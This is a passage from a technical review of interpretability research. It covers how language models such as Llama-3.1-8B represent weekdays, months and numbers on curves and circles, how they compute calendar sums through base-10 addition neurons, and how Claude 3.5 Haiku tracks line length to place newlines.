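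The same contrast appeared with a layout that Llama could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the 25 nodes of a five-by-five grid and generated a 2,048-word prompt from a random walk between neighbouring nodes. Over the course of the prompt, the model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along the matching sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a nine-by-nine cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the model's predictions up or down the grid and barely changed their horizontal position.

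The last test used Goodfire's car-in-a-valley network, where the predicted pictures stay coherent only along the curved path. The activation curve folds back on itself, so straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distances along the output curve, while distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99. This comparison is nearly circular, because the group computed the "output", a distribution over positions, from an activation's distance to points on the activation curve. The pictures are better evidence because they don't depend on that calculation.

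All of this favours curved paths for long moves, but it has much less bearing on the gap between neighbouring days, where the curved and straight paths nearly coincide. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is still 0.90 of a radius from the centre. The standard for what counts as normal is also weakest in this gap, because the output curve passes through seven observed averages and is interpolated between them, just as the activation curve is.

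### Activation plateaus

Gupta and colleagues wanted to find out what later layers do with a point in the gap, so they drew on earlier work on how networks respond to small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, pushed GPT-2's activations away from their real values and found that the output hardly changed at first. They called this range of little change an activation plateau.

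Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped such plateaus by blending real activations from pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word. They moved from one activation to the other in 50 steps after the first layer and tracked the output. The output barely changed, jumped, and then barely changed again between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". It changed at a nearly constant rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Untrained networks showed no jumps, and the jumps grew sharper with more training and, across the models they tried, with size.

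In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large after the change flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them, because blended activations drifted towards one of the two real ones. The plateaus vanished when they held the outputs of the MLP layers fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

They also measured sensitivity directly with the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. This norm was low on the plateaus and spiked at the boundaries.

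One explanation for the plateaus is error correction. A network that stores many overlapping features has to stop faint interference from building up, so it should suppress small disturbances and let real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated early activations towards one candidate feature, such as gender or wealth, or towards a mixture of two, until a late layer had changed by a set amount. If only the total size of the push mattered, the thresholds would trace an ellipse, a curve with exponent 2. The exponent was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts and about 2 for random directions, a small difference of the kind the theory predicts. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally effective features needs a push about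 5 per cent larger than the ellipse would predict.

### Seven places where little changes

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of spline through the seven weekday averages as the manifold-steering group, but they intervened much earlier. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they subtracted the original day's average from the activation at the weekday token and added a target, which could be any point on the ring. The line-length patch on Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same kind of subtraction and addition. They avoided arithmetic questions in the main test because a prompt that requires a weekday as the answer could make the response look discrete. The seven day names take 74 per cent of the probability just before the answer to such a question, compared with 2 per cent at the end of the ordinary sentences.

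In Llama-3.1-8B, steering in equal steps around the ring at layer 2 had very unequal effects. The output and the late activations barely moved while the steered point was near a weekday, then changed quickly on the way to the next one. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 instead produced a much smoother response.

They then computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 on a grid that covered the ring, its interior and some space outside it. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, and each minimum stretched along the line from the centre through that day. They call these lines spokes. The spokes fit the earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that Mistral's answer depends on a point's angle and hardly on its distance from the centre.

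The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between the days than at them, for small pushes in different directions.

| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The effect is large along the ring in two models. It is modest in the other directions and disappears in GPT-2 XL, so the case for seven discrete states is weaker in that model.

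Steering around the ring changes the scores of the day names, and that alone could produce seven peaks. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed 14 day-name tokens from the output before computing the probabilities. The signal shrank substantially, but all seven peaks remained, so the day names amplify the pattern without fully explaining it. The peaks also appeared in random sets of tokens, and the tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays.

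Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is one the model would normally produce, but they concede that nobody yet knows how reliable this sign is. A point halfway between the activations for "mist" and "dust" is presumably no more natural than one halfway between Monday and Tuesday, yet the output changes there at an ordinary rate. The fitted spline could also miss a continuous path between the days. If the model's path ran slightly to one side, the spline would still pass through sensitive regions. For these reasons, the group also looked for inputs whose activations might fill the gaps between the days.

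### Clock times, doubtful days and ordinary text

Time of day, the most obvious thing to look for between weekdays, shifted Llama's activations only slightly around the circle. On an evenly spaced ring, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so if "Monday" stood for midday, midnight would be nearly 26° away. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as in the Mistral experiment, but never by more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those caused by the hour.

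The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The direction along which clock times vary most is at 88° to that plane, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lies outside it.

Steering confirmed the separation. The group used 12 sentence openings that call for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and estimated the predicted hour from the model's next-token probabilities. If the ring represented time continuously, moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day should change the prediction by 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the part of the early-to-late shift that lies off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the most direct evidence against the ring representing time continuously, because it doesn't depend on any theory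 of plateaus.

Points between two days on the ring could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, the researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five grades of preference. If the ring represented this uncertainty, an even split should produce an activation midway between the two days. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, one on each day's spoke. The clusters moved inwards as the preference weakened. At an even split, their average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the sentence gave one day as certain, while the angle to the nearest spoke stayed about the same. The researchers analysed the two clusters separately because averaging them would have produced a false midpoint.

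Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. When they asked for larger additions, up to 20 days, the model became less certain, and the averages for each range of additions formed a separate circle. Together the circles made a shape like a curved cylinder. Here too, uncertainty varies along its own dimension, not in the space between one day and the next.

Neighbouring days are the only case this test can't settle, because their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The evidence about uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday is therefore weaker than the evidence about Monday and Wednesday. The group also took these readings at the full stop, not at the weekday. In ordinary text, the ring at later tokens is about a tenth of its size at the weekday.

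Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for any activations in the gaps between weekdays. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and projected the activations from the rest onto it. The gaps at first appeared full, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart.

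Much of that scatter was unrelated to the day. For each excerpt, the researchers swapped the final weekday for each of the other six, keeping the preceding text the same, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring and sometimes changes its size, but rarely rotates it. When a "Monday" lands in Tuesday's direction, it is usually because the text has shifted all seven days together.

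The subtraction matters to the conclusion. Real activations fall between the days' average positions, and six of the seven versions of each excerpt are artificial. But a context that gave the weekday an intermediate value should rotate the ring or spread out the clusters, and the researchers found no systematic rotation.

### Why both results can hold

The two groups disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions from the manifold-steering study and found both results in the same model. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one.

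At layer 2, a decoder can read the starting day perfectly from the weekday token, but a decoder at the answer position picks the right answer only 12 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy at the answer position does not pass 80 per cent until layer 18. The loop at layer 28 therefore represents the answers the model is about to give. Only a few layers remain after it to sharpen a blend, and the activation feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token.

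A smooth change at that point doesn't require a meaningful value between the days. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the model can give each day about half the probability. Probabilities can vary continuously even when the options are separate, as with a coin whose bias is adjustable. Following the curve can therefore be a good way to change an answer late in the network, even if the model doesn't use the curve as a scale for time.

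The choice of path also matters outside weekdays. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that steering in a straight line between two bell-shaped output distributions made the intermediate distributions too wide, while steering along a curve preserved their width. The intermediate points in that task are meaningful, since a mean of 500 lies between means of 300 and 700. On the weekday circle, the curve offers an orderly route from one day to another, but there is no evidence so far that the points between days have a meaning of their own.

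### Colour, temperature and age

Continuity is hard to test with weekdays because English has no word for the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. Existing studies of these concepts test parts of the question, but none combines early steering, a map of sensitivity and a check for real activations in the gaps.

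Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 between the average activations for different temperatures, colours, ages and weekdays. In tasks such as describing a temperature in words or naming the colour for a hex code (a six-character web colour label), the outputs changed smoothly. Plateaus have more layers in which to form after layer 19 than after layer 28. But the outputs also changed smoothly for weekdays, so smooth outputs at this depth don't show whether a concept is continuous or discrete.

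Ages are more promising than weekdays because Wurgaft and colleagues had an average activation for every whole number from 10 to 100, so much less of their curve is guesswork. Steering from 36 to 91 passes through dozens of observed values, and a point between 50 and 60 has an obvious meaning. But this evidence also comes from layer 28, so we can learn little from it about how the early layers treat an age.

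Dates come closest to satisfying the first condition, that real inputs fill the curve. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with release dates recorded as decimal years. The method looks for smooth functions of the date that a weighted sum of Llama 2 7B's activations can predict, then uses them to reconstruct the curve. Adding vectors that trace this curve shifted the model's answers about release years towards a chosen target. However, the fit penalizes sharp bends, so it could smooth over small clusters. A successful shift to a target year also doesn't show whether the model's answers change gradually or in steps along the way.

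Colour may lie between the two extremes. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, reports that hues form a continuous closed curve, but that the shades English speakers call green bunch tightly together. A concept can apparently vary continuously and still cluster around the words people use for it. The Jacobian test could show whether those clusters are also plateaus, with a rapid change where green gives way to blue.

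## Does the model calculate with the circles it stores?

Small networks trained only on modular addition calculate with circles by representing each number as an angle and adding the angles, so it was natural to guess that language models do calendar sums the same way. To find the month six months after August on a circle of twelve months, a model would add 180° to August's 240°. The result, 420°, is the same direction as 60°, where February is.

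Llama-3.1-8B also calculates that six months after August is February, but it uses a different method. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then maps 14 to February. It does the addition using circles for ordinary numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12.

### The clock algorithm

The guess came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out from its weights how it did this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It has three steps, with $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.

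1. The embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, which are two points on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates and combine the products to get the point for the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrix computes $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

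A single circle would barely separate the right answer from the closest wrong one. With 113 numbers on it, neighbouring points are only 3.2° apart, and the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of $k$, which put the numbers round the circle in five different orders, and adds the five scores. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores almost as high on one usually scores much lower on another. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance.

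However, a circle in the embedding doesn't guarantee that a network uses this algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on addition modulo 59, and some of them put the numbers on circles but used what the group calls the pizza algorithm. These networks average the two numbers' points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the sum from that line. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute more easily than products. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint. The network compensates by using several circles at once. One circle gave 33 per cent accuracy, and three gave 91 per cent.

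So even in a one-layer network, researchers can't infer the algorithm from the shape of the stored numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

The strongest case that language models use a clock comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, so they proposed a shape with both a straight part and circular parts. They model the activation for a number $a$ as

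$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{T}$$

with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Regression supplies the matrix $C$, which places these nine quantities in activation space. With a single period the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, every number has one position along a line and one on each of four circles.

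To find out whether the model uses this shape, they gave GPT-J a different sum, replaced the activation at the first number's token with the fitted helix for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a+b$ rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activation for $a$. The increase was 6.83 with the four circles but not the line, 6.13 with nine principal components, and 3.09 with a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so models probably also store something else about numbers.

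Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm.

The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. Any method that computes the right sum could leave a helix for that sum at the last token, whether or not it involves rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition formulas, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for $a+b$ also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

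Others had already found parts of this structure. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied a version of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They found that components with long periods approximate the answer, and components with short periods then determine details such as whether it is odd or even. Levy and Geva (2024) found a circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as they report in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. Rotating Llama's circle for the tens digit by half a turn, for example, should change 375 to 325. Such edits produced the exact number intended only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though about half the results were close.

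Periodic structure in number embeddings is weak evidence that a model calculates with circles. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model examined, in older word vectors, and even in a count of how often each number appears in the training text. The researchers also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network similar to a GRU, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe read a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance. The peak shows only that the average embeddings for the ten last digits differ, and the embeddings can vary so much around each average that the groups overlap.

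### August plus six makes fourteen

Feucht and colleagues tested the calendar case directly by asking Llama-3.1-8B "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. When the researchers tried offsets of up to two cycles, the model's errors followed a pattern that is hard to explain by rotation.

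| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | Offsets up to two cycles | Of these, answer doesn't wrap round | Answer wraps round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

A question about months wraps around when the count passes December, and a question about weekdays wraps around when it passes Sunday. On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so the two questions would be equally easy for a model that calculated by rotation.

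To find where Llama combines the month and the offset, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace that holds one chosen piece of information. It takes the activations $h_o$ and $h_c$ from two prompts and swaps only the part inside the subspace:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o)$$

The columns of $R$ are up to 16 orthogonal directions. Training adjusts these directions, but not the model, until the swap changes the answer in the intended way. If the subspace holds the starting month, a swap from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

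The offset reaches the question's last token at layer 15, and the starting month reaches it by layer 18. When the researchers swapped either one separately just before the layer 18 MLP, the model gave the intended answer in 93 to 99 per cent of tests across the three calendar tasks. Just after this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. From that point on, swapping the answer itself succeeded in 85 per cent of tests for months, 98 per cent for weekdays and 94 per cent for hours. This MLP therefore performs most of the computation that combines the two inputs. The answer to ordinary sums such as "6+8=" appears at the same place.

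The researchers found the calendar circle at the token for the starting month or day throughout the network, but at the last token they could not reliably detect it until layers 22 to 25. Their probes searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they might have missed a small circle. The patching experiments between tasks are stronger evidence because their outcome doesn't depend on detecting a shape.

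In one direction, the group copied the answer subspace from ordinary sums into month questions. If Llama represents the answer as a number at this stage, copying the activation from "6+8=" should make it answer "February" to any month question, and it usually did. On month questions, the edit succeeded about as often as the unedited model answers comparable questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40 per cent in all three tasks.

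Copying from month questions into sums is more revealing. When the patch came from "Six months after August", the model output 14. None of these patches raised the probability of a month. More than 60 per cent produced the predicted sum, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because calendar sums are small, so the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified.

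Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle. But patches from questions with these sums gave different numbers, so the activation at layer 18 still distinguishes them. This is the clearest evidence that the model has not yet reduced the sum to a month.

The same method shows where many wrong answers come from. When Llama got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into a sum revealed the right total (here 30) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

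The results for weekdays are less consistent. Patching worked best when Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, and these numberings conflict. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. This may be partly because English speakers disagree on whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday.

Small networks can also learn to convert a problem into addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication effectively replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise a fixed base to get that number. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their logarithms, which the network can do on circles.

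### Adding on several circles at once

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, works through 6 + 8 one circle at a time. On each circle, the model needs only the remainder after dividing by that circle's period. The table follows that example and adds a row for period 20.

| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
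|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The first three rows would be the same for a sum of 4, 14 or 24, which correspond to April, February and December. The circle with period 20 separates 4 from 14, and one with period 50 also separates 4 from 24. The short periods help with precision. On a circle with period 100, the numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could make the model confuse them, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

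To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find them in ordinary addition, then used the same probes to steer the model on calendar tasks. For a target sum $n'$, they set the angle on each circle to $360° \times n'/T$, where $T$ is the period. They used periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and added 20 and 50 for months and hours. Averaged over all prompts, the steering moved the answer to the intended day, month or hour. The probes were not trained on calendar questions, so this is good evidence that addition and the calendar tasks share a mechanism.

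But to steer the model, the researchers had to enlarge each circle to ten times its natural radius, and even then the results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls its own story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The weekday test also covered only targets 0 to 6. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 can't distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 13, which fall on different days of the week, so the model must get that distinction from something the researchers didn't steer.

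### Twenty-eight neurons

The neurons in Llama's MLPs are better suited to this kind of addition than simple ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the activation $h$ and multiplies them, after passing the first through a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU:

$$\text{output of neuron } i = \text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)\,d_i$$

The neuron reads its input along $g_i$ and $u_i$ and writes its output along $d_i$. The angle-addition formulas require products of coordinates, which this kind of neuron can compute directly.

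Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose writing direction lay largely within the answer subspace for addition. They chose the cutoff by eye and found 28, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP neurons. The same cutoff gave neurons for months, weekdays and hours, and all but one of these, an hours neuron, were among the 28. They then set different neurons in this layer to zero and left the other layers unchanged. The table's calendar rows cover offsets of up to one cycle, and the unedited accuracies differ slightly from those in the earlier test.

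| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of what this MLP contributes. The model's arithmetic must also depend on other components, since accuracy stays far above chance without these neurons. When only these 28 were left in the layer, most of the additional errors in ordinary addition came from sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

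The neurons fall into separate clusters for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-5 cluster gives the same response to sums that differ by five, and it writes into the plane of the period-5 circle. We can think of its output as an arrow in that plane, whose length and sign depend on how strongly the neuron responds. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum of the period-5 arrows points roughly two fifths of the way round the circle, which is the position of 22. The arrows from the clusters for periods 2, 10 and 20 add up in the same way to give the position of 22 on their own circles, which lie in planes at right angles to one another.

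For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input with $g_i$ and the other with $u_i$. In one period-5 neuron, the first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The other 11 neurons read both inputs with both vectors. Two neurons respond to parity, one of them when both inputs are even. Setting only these two to zero moved probability from the correct month to neighbouring months of the wrong parity, as we would expect if the long circles give an approximate answer and the short ones make it more precise.

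This is more detail than Kantamneni and Tegmark had on how the model adds. The neurons supply products, and their outputs sum to about the right angle. Nobody has shown from the weights that these neurons implement the angle-addition formulas for cosine and sine term by term, although Nanda and colleagues came close to showing this for the small network.

### What the calendar circle is for

Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the weekday and month circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks now looks too strong for Llama. The patching experiments they based it on still fit the newer account well, because they changed only the starting day or month. If August becomes September, the answer to "six months after" should become March whether the model rotates a circle or adds 6 to 9.

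The calendar circle is therefore an input to the calculation, in the sense that later layers can use it to identify the month in the question. The number circles at layer 18 do the adding. The calendar circle that appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25 represents the answer. The weekday loop that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 also belongs to this last stage.

The model has to convert a month into a number before adding. No weighted sum of a month's two coordinates on the twelve-month circle gives its position on a circle with period 10, so the conversion needs either a nonlinear step or information from outside the circle's plane. The conversion is complete by layer 18, where one period-10 neuron responds to "seven months after June" much as it does to "seven hours after 06:00". When Engels and colleagues patched Llama 3 8B so that only the two coordinates of the calendar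 circle remained, it still gave mostly appropriate answers. If Llama 3 8B also adds in base 10, its middle layers can evidently make the conversion from the circle alone.

However, Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn against assuming that other models work the same way, so Mistral 7B could still be rotating its calendar circles. No one tested questions that require counting backwards, such as "four months before July", or questions about the distance between two months.

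### One mechanism or a bag of heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a very different account of the same kind of neurons. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. They conclude that the models use a large collection of simple rules, each favouring some answers over others, rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. They call this collection a "bag of heuristics".

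In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the inputs or the result. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68", it raises the logit of 158, and neurons that respond to other patterns raise it further until it is the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, such as a range of values or a remainder after division.

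Nikankin and colleagues then removed one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the type, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons chosen to fit the numbers in a single prompt damaged the answer far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. The heuristics therefore predict which neurons matter for which sum.

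Many of these heuristics look like parts of the circles. "The first number is even" describes a neuron with period 2, and the period-5 neuron that responds to certain hours and offsets would count as a narrow rule if we looked at it alone. The bag-of-heuristics account doesn't explain why the period-5 neurons also write into the plane of the period-5 circle, or why their combined output points to the right remainder. An unordered collection of rules wouldn't need this arrangement. Grouping the neurons by period also explains why the model uses the same ones for sums, months and hours.

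At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the partial neurons for addition form one mechanism when grouped by period. It is less clear how far this extends. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in one layer because they write to the answer subspace for addition, while Nikankin and colleagues examined 3,200 for each of the four operations. About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation, so multiplication and division may need a separate explanation. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features to add, but think these are only part of a more complex mechanism.

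Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a broader test on GPT-J. They fitted the inputs to its 4,587 most important neurons with a formula that contains only linear terms and waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs. A few periods thus describe most of what these neurons contribute, but the remaining quarter may come from rules that don't involve any circle.

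The bag of heuristics may better describe the step from 14 to February, which Feucht and colleagues did not trace. Llama's accuracy on month questions was 100 per cent for totals up to 12, 68 per cent for totals from 13 to 24, and 31 per cent for totals from 25 to 36. A general rule for subtracting twelves should not lose accuracy so quickly. Learned associations could produce this decline if they are strong for common totals and weak for rare ones.

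## How does a model use curves to decide where a line of text should end?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed maximum line width, it uses its curves more directly than Llama-3.1-8B, which stores the months on one circle and does addition on others. One curve represents the number of characters in the current line, and another represents the line width. Attention heads rotate the first curve onto the second, and later layers can use the result to determine how much room is left. Gurnee and colleagues traced most of this computation from the tokens to the predicted newline.

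### Eight characters left

Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often have line breaks at a fixed width. A model trained on such text has to predict the newlines as well as the words, although nothing in its input states the line width or the number of characters in each token.

The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The current line has reached the word "called", and the next word is "aluminum". The model takes four steps to place the newline correctly.

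1. Count the characters in the current line, which gives 42.
2. Infer the line width from the earlier lines, which gives 50.
3. Compare the two, which leaves 8 characters.
4. Check the next word. With its space and full stop, "aluminum" needs 10 characters, so the line has to end here.

A shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

The second step is harder than it looks because lines end at word boundaries, so few are exactly 50 characters long. Each earlier line gives only a range for the width, which must be at least the length of that line but too short to fit the next word as well.

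To test the model systematically, the researchers removed all the newlines from a varied collection of prose and put new ones in at the last word boundary within $k$ characters. They did this for 28 widths, from $k = 15$ to $k = 150$ in steps of five. At every width, the model predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### The character count

The group first tried probes and patching but made little progress. They trained probes for a single number along a line, did not yet distinguish the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to hold the width only at newline tokens. They made more progress with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which traces how features excite or inhibit one another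 on one prompt.

Ten features represent the length of the current line. Two of them appeared in the graph for the aluminum passage, and the researchers found the rest by averaging every feature's activity at each character count. Like place cells, each feature responds over a limited range. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most character counts, and the ranges get wider towards the end of the line. Dictionaries of other sizes gave features with very similar ranges.

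To see the shape behind these features, the group averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a curve like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The ten features alone reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

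A linear probe can reach an $R^2$ of 0.985 on such a curve by reading a single direction, just as a point's height on an upright wire spring is enough to determine how far along the wire it is. The curve still turns in other directions, and a later layer can use those turns.

The probe's errors don't show that the representation is curved either. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about five characters. The researchers also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, which doesn't assume a straight line, and its typical error was five characters too.

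Two interventions show that the model uses the six dimensions. In the first, the researchers set the leading components of the count averages to zero at one early layer, and removed the same number of random dimensions as a baseline. Zeroing the count components made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed them elsewhere. This kind of ablation can mislead if other features share the dimensions. The researchers consider such sharing less likely here because the count is present at nearly every token, which leaves other features little opportunity to use the same space.

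The second intervention, swapping the character count, changes where the model breaks the line even when the swap is confined to the six dimensions. The researchers made the swap in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens of the aluminum passage, "also" and "called". Because "called" comes six characters after "also", they kept the two false counts six apart.

### Rotating one curve onto another

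The model represents the line width at the newline tokens, where a separate family of features responds to the number of characters since the previous newline. The current line's character count is at a different position, so only attention can compare the two, which it does through the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

Gurnee and colleagues used the attribution graph to identify an attention head that activates features for the approaching end of a line, which they called a boundary head. They took the directions of their 150 probes for character count and 150 for line width, and compared every count with every width before and after applying this head's matrices. In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the equal width, but the highest cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Multiplying the counts by $W_Q$ and the widths by $W_K$ raises the highest similarity to nearly 1, and each count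 then matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

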